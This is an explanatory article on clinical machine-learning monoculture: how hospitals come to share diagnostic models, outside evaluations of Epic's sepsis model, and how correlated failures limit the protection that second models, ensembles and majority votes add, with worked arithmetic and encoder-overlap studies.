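# Technological fixes for a clinical machine-learning monoculture: diverse models, ensembles and independent human judgement

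## What is a clinical machine-learning monoculture?

In a clinical machine-learning monoculture, many hospitals or clinicians use the same model, or models that share major components, to help diagnose patients or predict what will happen to them. Developers train such a model on records or images from past cases with known diagnoses, adjusting it until its outputs fit those diagnoses. The opposite arrangement, in which different hospitals use different models, is called a polyculture. Both terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single crop.

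The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used "monoculture" for the case where everybody relies on exactly the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the term to include systems that are built alike because they share a dataset, a pretrained network or a supplier. For example, rival companies may have trained their products on the same archive of chest X-rays, in which case a hospital that buys both gets less variety than it appears to. To soften the effects, engineers often use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one (by averaging their scores, for example), or a human-in-the-loop design, in which a person reviews or makes the final decision.

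Bommasani and colleagues are concerned with outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get the bad outcome from every system they meet. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two models are each wrong about one patient in ten and their errors are independent, both would be wrong about one patient in a hundred. If the two are the same model, both are wrong about one in ten, and the ratio is 10. Two very accurate models can still have a high ratio if their few errors affect the same patients.

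The usual measures of accuracy do not reveal a monoculture, as an invented screening programme shows. Suppose a model reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have breast cancer. It flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people it catches, is 90%. It clears 9,405 of the 9,900 women without cancer, so its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is 95%. The other 495 get a false alarm, so only 90 of the 585 flagged women have cancer, a positive predictive value of 15%. None of these percentages identifies the ten women whose cancer the model missed. If those ten take the same images to a second hospital that runs the same model, it will miss all ten again. A different model with the same 90% sensitivity might catch most of them or might not, and the published accuracy of the two models does not show which.

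### Three problems, and what each fix is for

Under the one word monoculture sit three problems that need different remedies.

Hospitals that use the same model can all fail in the same week, for example when a vendor ships a faulty update or a new scanner produces images unlike those in the training data. Polyculture, in which hospitals use different models, limits a defect in one product to the hospitals that use it. If all the models are equally accurate, the expected number of missed patients across the country stays the same, but a very bad week everywhere becomes less likely. A patient who only ever visits one hospital does not benefit from other hospitals using different models.

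A patient can also get the same error at every second opinion, as the ten women did. To prevent this, differently built models have to assess the same patient. A hospital can run a second model from another supplier and send disagreements to arbitration, a further review that settles the case, or it can combine both models in an ensemble. An ensemble that every hospital buys is still a single model in use everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) count this in monoculture's favour in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. So a health system could largely solve the second-opinion problem and still leave all its hospitals exposed to one faulty update.

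A clinician's independent judgement can weaken even where only one hospital uses the model. A radiologist who sees the software's mark before forming a view may adopt it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own evidence should have led to another, and where it is strong, the clinician's review adds little. The fixes change workflow and display. The clinician may record a judgement before seeing the model's answer, or the hospital may combine human and machine opinions formed separately. A screen may show where several models disagree. Under a deferral rule, the system passes some cases to the clinician without answering them. Changing suppliers does little for this problem, because clinicians can rely too heavily on any model.

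### How hospitals come to share models

The most direct route to a monoculture is the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps its patients' charts. Its vendor can run a prediction inside the chart with little extra work for the hospital. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals and found that 53% used records from one company, Epic. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their record vendor. In 2024, according to the federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 90% of hospitals on the market-leading record system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals on all other systems. The brief also reported that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had vendor models,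 but this figure covered only models embedded in or launched from the record, so the later 74% does not necessarily show a decline.

These figures fall well short of a pure monoculture. Many hospitals mix sources. In the 2025 survey, 68% of hospitals using predictive AI had third-party models, either alongside or instead of their record vendor's, and 55% had models of their own. Of the hospitals that used AI to help interpret medical images, 73% got it solely from sources other than their record vendor. The survey recorded the kind of source but not the product, so radiology departments may be using a variety of products or may have settled on a few other suppliers.

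Training data is a less visible route to monoculture. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) reviewed studies published from 2015 to 2019 that had trained image-based diagnostic algorithms on American patients. They could identify where the patients came from in 56 studies. Of these, 22 included patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. Pennsylvania came next with 5, and 34 states appeared in none. A summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), adds that 71% of the 56 studies used patients from at least one of the top three states, and 60% used patients only from those states. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* found that more than half of the databases used for clinical models worldwide came from the United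 States or China.

The three-state finding gives reason to suspect that many of these models, whoever built them, had little chance to learn disease patterns that are common in rural Alabama but rare in Boston. But Kaushal and colleagues counted research papers, not products in use, and did not test whether the algorithms did worse in the 34 absent states. Two studies from California may also rest on patients from quite different hospitals.

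The third route is the pretrained encoder, a network already trained on large amounts of data to turn images or text into features that a diagnostic model can use. A developer with a few thousand labelled scans will usually train a small classifier on an existing encoder's features, because this costs less than training a whole network from scratch. If the encoder discards some faint texture in the image, no classifier that sees only its features can recover it.

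The experiments only partly support that reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues found that training models on shared data reliably increased homogenization in three standard datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. When they built models for different tasks on one shared encoder (CLIP for images, RoBERTa for text), the results were mixed, which surprised them. Training only a simple final layer on frozen features gave consistently more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning, which also adjusts the encoder's weights. These were general image and language tasks. For diagnostic models, then, a shared encoder is a reason to check for shared failures, but not yet evidence of them.

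### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied deployed case is a warning system for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs and kills quickly if treatment is late. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it. Every 15 minutes, it computes a risk score from the patient's chart. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this first version as a regression with static coefficients, so every hospital ran the same formula with the same weights, which is a monoculture in the narrow sense.

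In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own centre, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It identified 183 patients whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics, or 7% of those with sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

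Part of the gap comes from a dispute over what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and clinically irrelevant. The definition matters more in a monoculture than in a single hospital's model because every customer receives it with the vendor's software.

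Hospitals that used the same software shared its weakness, but the size of that weakness depended on their patients. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with areas under the curve ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

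Later work suggests that the model's scores may themselves depend on clinicians' judgement. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults at Michigan, in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when every score during the stay was counted. But many of those scores came after clinicians had begun to act, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics reflects the doctor's own suspicion. Hiding the score from doctors therefore stops it from influencing them, but their decisions can still influence the score.

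Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different learning method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally.

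| Measure, range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but it still produced a great many false alarms. The score at which it caught 60% of cases varied from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so no hospital could safely use another's threshold. Its measured performance also depends on the method of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found an area under the curve of 0.86 when each patient counted once and 0.62 when each prediction did.

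The second version is still a monoculture under the wider definition, because hospitals share the supplier, the learning method and the definition of sepsis, even though the weights now differ between them. One inherited gap is that first-hour scores vary too much in patients without a blood count, so Epic advises against relying on them. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis encounters at the four systems, because those patients were already septic within the first hour and had no usable score. Local tuning cannot make up for the missing blood count, but a model built on other inputs might cover some of these patients.

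### Why diagnosis differs from hiring

Most of the theory of monoculture was developed around job applications. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object on moral grounds to what they call systemic exclusion, in which one algorithm, or several similar ones, screens applicants for most of the openings in a sector, so the same people are rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) summarises their argument that this is unfair to the people excluded even if the algorithm's overall accuracy is high.

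Hedden and Raghavan have a strong reply about jobs. With 100 candidates and 90 posts, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If they do share one, each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Polyculture changes only who the ten are. They allow that polyculture would lead to more people being hired if each firm took everyone above a fixed score, but object that this implicitly assumes extra jobs.

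Diagnoses, unlike jobs, are not limited in number, so one patient can get a correct diagnosis without another losing one. Suppose 100 people with a cancer each have images read at two clinics by models with 90% sensitivity. If the clinics use the same model and the images are the same, both clinics miss the cancer in the same ten people. If the two models' failures were unrelated, both would miss it in about one person, so about nine more people would get a correct diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan set aside the fixed-score case for hiring, but it is the normal case in medicine, so their reply does not apply there.

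The contrast with hiring is weaker when treatment is scarce, because patients then compete for an intensive-care bed, a biopsy slot or a nurse's attention to the next alert. Diagnosis can also produce false alarms, which have no real counterpart for job-seekers. If two unrelated models each have 95% specificity, at least one of them will flag nearly 10% of healthy people, compared with 5% for a single model. Many patients also get only one reading, whereas a job-seeker may apply to dozens of firms. Repeated failure is a risk for patients who ask for a second opinion, transfer between hospitals or return for screening every year.

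### How much is documented

Epic's sepsis model is a documented case of one clinical model spreading to hundreds of hospitals and performing poorly in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled tests of several of the company's models, including those for deterioration and readmission, and found lower and more variable accuracy than the company had reported.

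The claim that hospital after hospital fails the same patients is mostly an inference. Wong and colleagues analysed each health system separately and shared no patient data between them, so their results cannot show whether a patient missed in Ann Arbor would also have been missed in Cleveland. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, but a local audit only compares a model with local diagnoses, so it cannot show whether a patient would get a different result at another hospital.

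The broadest direct evidence of joint failure comes from outside medicine. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an analysis of nine commercial models for text, images and speech. Some people got the wrong result from every available model, and joint failures and joint successes were both more common than expected by chance. The lead author, Connor Toups, said his team could not trace the effect on anyone's life because they did not know what data the systems had learned from or where customers were using them.

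The way researchers define sepsis would also hide the worst cases, even in a well-designed study. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whom the model missed and no clinician treated for infection would enter the data as a patient without sepsis.

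## How much protection does a second model add?

A second model helps only with the patients whom the first gets wrong, so its value depends on how often the two go wrong together. Suppose each misses a share p of the people who have a disease. If their misses are unrelated, both miss p × p of them. If not, the sum needs a correction. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the chance that two programs fail on the same case as the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures, a measure of how far the failures go together. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p), its value for two identical models, gives the failure correlation φ (phi), so that:

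share that both miss = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

If each model misses 10% of cases (p = 10%), both miss the same case 1% of the time when the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. Once one model has missed a patient, the other misses the same patient with probability p + φ(1 − p), which is 55% at φ = 0.5. In the invented screening programme, the model missed ten women's cancers. A second model with φ = 0.5 would find four or five of them, compared with nine if φ were 0.

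The correlation (φ) can also be negative, if one model does especially well where the other fails. If both models miss 10% of patients, φ cannot fall below about −0.11, at which point each model catches every patient the other misses. Unequal miss rates also limit how high φ can be. If one model misses 10% and the other 20%, φ cannot exceed 0.67, even when the better model misses only patients whom the worse one also misses.

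### The price in false alarms

A hospital gets the full benefit of a second model only if it acts whenever either model flags a patient, which means it also gets the false alarms of both. If two models err independently and each wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, together they flag 19%, because both clear only 81%. Suppose each model also has 90% sensitivity, in a programme with 100 women who have cancer and 9,900 who do not. The first model finds 90 cancers and raises 990 false alarms, or 11 for each cancer found. Adding the second finds nine more cancers and raises 891 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra cancer.

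When the two models' errors are correlated, the second model catches fewer of the cancers the first one missed, but it also adds fewer false alarms. The figures below are for two models that each miss 10% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy women.

| Correlation φ, for misses and for false alarms | Cancers that both miss | Healthy women whom at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
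| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The table assumes that misses and false alarms are equally correlated, but they may not be. If the misses had a correlation of 0.8 while the false alarms were uncorrelated, the second model would find fewer than two extra cancers, with the same 891 false alarms. A hospital therefore needs to measure both correlations before it buys a second model.

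It could instead act only when both models flag a patient. With unrelated models, that rule cuts false alarms to 1% but misses 19% of cancers. A majority vote among three models does much better overall, missing 2.8% of cancers and flagging 2.8% of healthy women, but only if the models are unrelated.

### Why separately built models fail together

Software engineers debated that assumption in the 1980s while designing controls for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs give. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that keeping the teams apart does not make their programs' failures independent.

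Their argument starts from the difficulty of a case, which they define as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. For any one case, two programs picked at random fail independently, so the chance that both fail is the difficulty squared. Nobody knows which case will come next, however, so the overall rate is an average over cases, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

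share on which both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, the probability that the programs fail together is higher than the product of their failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins that each give tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin gives tails half the time, but both give tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

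In medicine the gap could be far larger. Suppose that 90% of cancers are easy and any model misses 2% of them, while the other 10% (such as small tumours in dense tissue) are hard and any model misses 82% of them. Each model then misses 10% of cancers overall. Both models miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, of cancers, compared with 1% if their failures were unrelated. The failure correlation is 0.64, even though the models need not share any data, code or supplier. Once one model has missed a cancer, the chance that it is a hard one rises from 10% to 82%, so the other model will probably miss it too.

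Under these conditions, majority voting is hardly better than using a single model. A majority of three misses 9.3% of the cancers in this example. A majority of five misses 9.6%, and the figure rises towards 10% as more models are added, because the few that spot a hard case are outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee found this in general. When more than half of all possible programs would fail on a case, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A hospital that acts on a flag from any single model does miss fewer cancers with each model it adds. Three models all miss 5.5% of the cancers and ten all miss 1.4%, but false alarms also increase with every model.

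Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried distributions they thought plausible. In one of these, no more than a tenth of the programs failed on any given case. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion still took 17 programs, compared with five if they failed independently.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee treated all the programs as products of one process, so a case that was hard for one was hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each development method its own pattern of difficulty. For two programs developed by different methods, the covariance between their patterns replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance can be negative, so the two programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were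 independent.

In the cancer example, suppose each model still misses 10% of cancers, but the tenth that is hard for one model has no overlap with the tenth that is hard for the other. Only 0.36% of cancers are then missed by both, compared with 1% if the failures were unrelated. A model that reads scans and one that reads blood results might come close to this if tumours that are faint on a scan show up clearly in the blood.

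In a 2001 review of the field, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They were also wary of systems that use different sensors, because the developers of each system may still make mistakes in handling the same situations. They did accept the weaker and more useful conclusion that if two methods are equally reliable but tend to fail on different cases, a pair of programs with one from each method will, on average, fail together less often than a pair from a single method.

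The requirement that the two methods be equally reliable matters because a second method can differ greatly from the first and still be so much worse that the hospital would do better with two models of the first kind. For majority votes among three programs, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix, and Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make such a vote worse.

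### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence comes from the same period. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

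Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If failures were unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 126 cases on which two or more failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

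The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee proposed, or that testing may remove the mistakes unique to one program and leave the shared ones. If testing has the same effect on diagnostic models, the remaining errors of a hospital's well-validated products may overlap more than those of rough prototypes.

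The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that multiple versions were useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of these programs were on average ten times more reliable than single programs, but some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A favourable average therefore gives a hospital little assurance about the particular pair or trio it chooses.

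### The effective number of models

When a system averages several models' scores, correlation limits how much the averaging can steady the result. Suppose M models have errors of equal variance, and every pair has correlation ρ (rho). The variance of their average is the variance of one model multiplied by [1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M. For uncorrelated models the factor would be 1/M, so the group is worth

M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

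uncorrelated models, which is its effective number. Four models at ρ = 0.5 count as 1.6. Ten count as 1.8, and no number of them can exceed 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as M grows. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, apply it to models that outline structures in medical images, where pools of four were worth between about 1.6 and 2.9.

In a study outside medicine, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The models are now old. The measure also inflates the correlation somewhat, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to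 every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they shared was a lack of knowledge.

The effective number describes the variance of an average, not the chance that every model misses the same patient, which depends on more than the correlation between pairs. Suppose four models each miss 10% of cancers and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, so that their effective number is 1.6. If all four always give the same answer on half of the cancers and are unrelated on the other half, all four miss 5% of the cancers. If instead all four always catch 82% of the cancers and each independently misses 55% of the rest, the miss rates and correlations are the same, but all four miss only 1.7%. With more models, the share that all of them miss would stay at 5% in the first arrangement and fall towards zero in the second. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single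 correlation coefficient could capture shared failure.

### Shared failure compared with what?

The homogenization ratio is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected by chance. For two models with the same miss rate p, it equals 1 + φ(1 − p)/p. The ratio is 1 when failures are unrelated and 5.5 when p is 10% and φ is 0.5.

The same correlation gives a much higher ratio when failures are rare. With p at 1%, a φ of 0.5 produces a ratio of about 50, although the share of patients missed by both models is only 0.5% instead of 5.5%. The pair of programs that failed together 325 times has a ratio of about 150 and a φ of only 0.22. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many patients are affected, and anyone who reports it should also report the joint miss rate.

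Bommasani and colleagues also offer a version of the ratio for groups, which is useful where privacy rules prevent researchers from following individuals between hospitals. Suppose two models each miss 5% of cancers among three-quarters of patients and 25% among the remaining quarter. Both miss 10% overall, and the group ratio is 1.75. This ratio reflects the variance that Eckhardt and Lee described, but between groups instead of cases. It measures only the overlap that comes from differences between the groups, and the models may share many more failures within each group.

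Researchers also use kappa, which measures how often two models are right or wrong together beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each miss 10% of cancers, independently of each other, will agree on 82% of cancers, mostly because both are right. If their misses are correlated at φ = 0.5, they agree on 91%, and κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. κ equals φ when the models have equal miss rates, and the two measures diverge as the difference between the miss rates grows.

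All these measures need a baseline for how much agreement to expect by chance, known as the null model. The usual baseline accounts only for each model's accuracy. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) also accounted for the difficulty of each question. Across 72 language models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this removed much of the apparent excess agreement, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted.

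The choice of baseline also matters in the cancer example. The joint miss rate of 6.8% is nearly seven times what one would expect from accuracy alone, but exactly what one would expect after allowing for easy and hard cancers. The same patients go undiagnosed either way, but the remedy depends on why the models miss the same cancers. If difficulty explains the overlap, another model of the same kind will add little, and the hospital probably needs a different sort of test. If the models still share more misses than expected after allowing for difficulty, shared components become a likelier cause, and a different supplier may help.

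Researchers usually have to estimate difficulty from the models' own failures. When Jo and colleagues looked only at models from OpenAI, the excess correlation became indistinguishable from noise, but it reappeared as they added models from other developers. If the models are all alike, a question they all get wrong just looks hard. Similarly, a cancer that every image model on the market misses would count as a hard case even if an experienced radiologist would spot it at once. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They advise deciding on theoretical grounds what the baseline may explain, then checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines.

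### Does more diversity mean more accuracy?

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995) that when a system averages its models' scores, the squared error of the average equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of their scores from the average. Suppose a patient has cancer, so the right score is 1, and three models give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average score is 0.6, and their squared distances from it are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.06. The squared error of the average is therefore 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

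Averaging several models' scores never gives a larger squared error than the models have on average, and for models of a given accuracy, the error is smaller the more they disagree. But models rarely disagree more without becoming less accurate, and a good average can still lead to a missed diagnosis. If three models scored a patient with cancer at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and the hospital acted only on scores above 0.5, the average of 0.47 would lead it to miss a cancer that one model had detected.

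The connection is even looser for yes-or-no answers. Choi and colleagues cite Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) for the finding that measures of diversity need not track gains in accuracy, and arithmetic shows why. If three unrelated models each miss 30% of cancers, any two of them disagree on 42% of cancers, and their majority vote misses 21.6%. If each model misses 10% instead, any two disagree on only 18%, yet the majority vote misses 2.8%.

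Diversity can make an ensemble worse even when its models are equally accurate. Suppose three models each miss 10% of cancers, and every missed cancer is missed by exactly two of them. Any two of the models disagree on 10% of cancers, and the majority vote of all three misses 15%. Three copies of a single one of these models would never disagree, and their majority vote would miss 10%.

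## Do separately built clinical models fail on different patients?

Measuring how much two models' errors overlap requires running both on the same patients and recording which patients each model gets wrong. Researchers have done this for a handful of medical imaging tasks. They found that models failed on the same patients more often than expected by chance, but the amount of overlap varied widely between tasks, and few of the models were products that hospitals buy.

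### Counting the people whom every system fails

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, record failures in a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. They call it a systemic failure when every system fails for the same person. As with the homogenization ratio, they compare the number of systemic failures with the number expected if the systems failed independently.

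Stanford HAI's account of this work covers nine commercial systems, including three that recognise spoken digits. Those three failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If their failures were unrelated, all three would fail on the same 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

Updates did little for cases that every system failed. Between 2020 and 2022, when one system improved, on average only 10% of its gains were on cases that both rivals had failed, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have corrected. In one year, Amazon's system for judging the tone of a text became correct on 78 texts that all three systems had misjudged, but began to misjudge 78 others that both rivals already got wrong. If diagnostic models behave the same way, an update could raise a model's published accuracy without helping the patients whom every other model fails.

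The medical part of the study used 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. Two well-known models and two board-certified dermatologists had classified every lesion as malignant or benign. On the darkest skin, the two models misclassified the same lesion 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. This comparison already accounts for the models' error rates, so the disparity is separate from the lower accuracy on dark skin that earlier work had found in both models and doctors. A second model therefore offered less protection to patients with dark skin.

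The dermatologists showed no significant disparity of this kind, but their readings were not independent. In every skin-tone group, their readings agreed beyond chance by more than the models' did. The study included only two models and two doctors, so it cannot show whether either pair is typical.

Hard cases explain part of the overlap. The two models failed together about as often as expected by chance on lesions that both dermatologists classified correctly, but still more often than chance on lesions that both dermatologists got wrong. In this small sample, a second model was therefore closest to an independent check on the lesions that doctors already diagnosed well.

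But human difficulty does not fully explain the failures. One of the commercial datasets consisted of photographs of facial expressions, each labelled by ten people. All three systems failed more often on photographs the labellers disagreed about, but they also failed on some where all or most of the labellers agreed. Toups and colleagues suspected that shared data and components also contributed, but could not test this without knowing how the companies had built their systems.

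### Eleven encoders and five tasks

Choi and colleagues avoided that problem by building the models themselves from public encoders. Their audit, CoFailMed, covers segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels of an image that belong to a structure such as a tumour. They froze 11 pretrained encoders, so that training could not change their weights, and trained four heads on each. A head is the small final layer that turns the encoder's features into an outline. The four heads on each encoder differed only in the random numbers used in training.

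They scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which compares the area the model marked with the area in the reference outline:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (model's area + reference area)

A perfect outline scores 1, and one that misses the structure entirely scores 0. If the model and the reference each mark 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 0.8.

Choi and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of models' Dice scores across the test images. A high correlation means that the two models tend to outline the same images badly. They separated pairs with a close common origin from the rest. A pair counted as close if both heads used the same checkpoint (saved set of encoder weights), or if they used the two sizes of the DINOv2 encoder that were released together.

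| Structure to outline | Test images | Correlation, same checkpoint or release | Correlation, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp | 120 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Left ventricle of the heart | 977, from 50 patients | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Brain tumour region | 3,365, from 146 patients | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Optic cup (in the eye) | 95 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Optic disc (in the eye) | the same 95 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The high figures for close pairs are unsurprising, since about four-fifths of those pairs are one frozen encoder with two versions of the same simple head. But they show that two vendors who each train a small head on the same public encoder may be selling models that fail on nearly the same cases. The last column matters more to a hospital that has already chosen models with different encoders. Its models' failures would differ a good deal on the eye images, but much less on polyps.

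To turn this into an effective number of models, Choi and colleagues counted an outline as a failure if its score fell in the lowest third of all the models' scores for that task. By this standard, the average effective number for four different encoders ranged from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc. The cut-off is relative, so a "failure" on an easy task could be an outline that a doctor would accept, and even a poor outline does not necessarily mean a missed disease.

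A buyer would probably choose the most accurate models, so the study also tested pools chosen that way. It used half of the cases to find the best encoder in each family, kept the top four of these, and measured shared failure on the other half. Across 200 random splits on each of seven tasks, the effective number fell below 2 in 65% of splits. This happened in every split for polyps, hearts, brain tumours and skin lesions, but in no more than 2% of splits for the optic disc and the hippocampus. Picking the best model from each of four families therefore gave good variety on some tasks and very little on others.

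### Checkpoint, family and architecture

With a larger pool of 17 encoders, Choi and colleagues could also compare members of the same family, such as the small and large versions of ResNet, a standard image network. The pairs ranked in the same order on all five tasks.

| What the two models share | Correlation of Dice scores, range over five tasks |
|---|---|
| The same checkpoint | 0.96–0.99 |
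| The same family, but different checkpoints | 0.40–0.75 |
| Neither | 0.19–0.65 |

Heads on the same checkpoint receive identical features, so they all miss the same details. Encoders from the same family have separate weights but share a design and often a training recipe. Encoders from different families are still tested on the same images, and their heads were trained on the same labelled images.

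Model family made less difference to the correlation than the task did. Within a task, pairs of models from the same family had correlations only 0.09 to 0.21 higher than pairs from different families. Across tasks, the correlation for pairs from different families ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. So if a hospital knows only that two models come from different families, it can tell fairly little about how often they will fail together.

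Models that shared only a broad architecture were also much less correlated than models that shared a checkpoint. Five of the encoders were vision transformers of similar size that their developers had pretrained in different ways. On the optic disc, their average correlation was 0.24, almost the same as for different encoders in general, while heads sharing any one of these encoders reached 0.97. However, networks with no pretraining resembled others of the same architecture more than those of a different one. The experiments do not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training method.

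Difficult images did not explain the extra similarity between close pairs either. Choi and colleagues estimated each image's difficulty from the scores of one set of encoder families, then removed its effect from the scores of the others. The gap in similarity between close pairs and other pairs grew on every task. Close pairs also tended to make errors in the same parts of an image. This is fairly good evidence that a shared checkpoint causes shared failures beyond those due to image difficulty.

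### Why fine-tuning did not reliably help

Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, so it might make the models less alike. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned all 11 encoders on polyps and the optic cup, using two learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step.

| Optic cup | Frozen | Fine-tuned, higher rate | Fine-tuned, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same checkpoint or release | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
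| Correlation, other pairs | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of four encoders | 2.42 | 1.65 | 1.75 |

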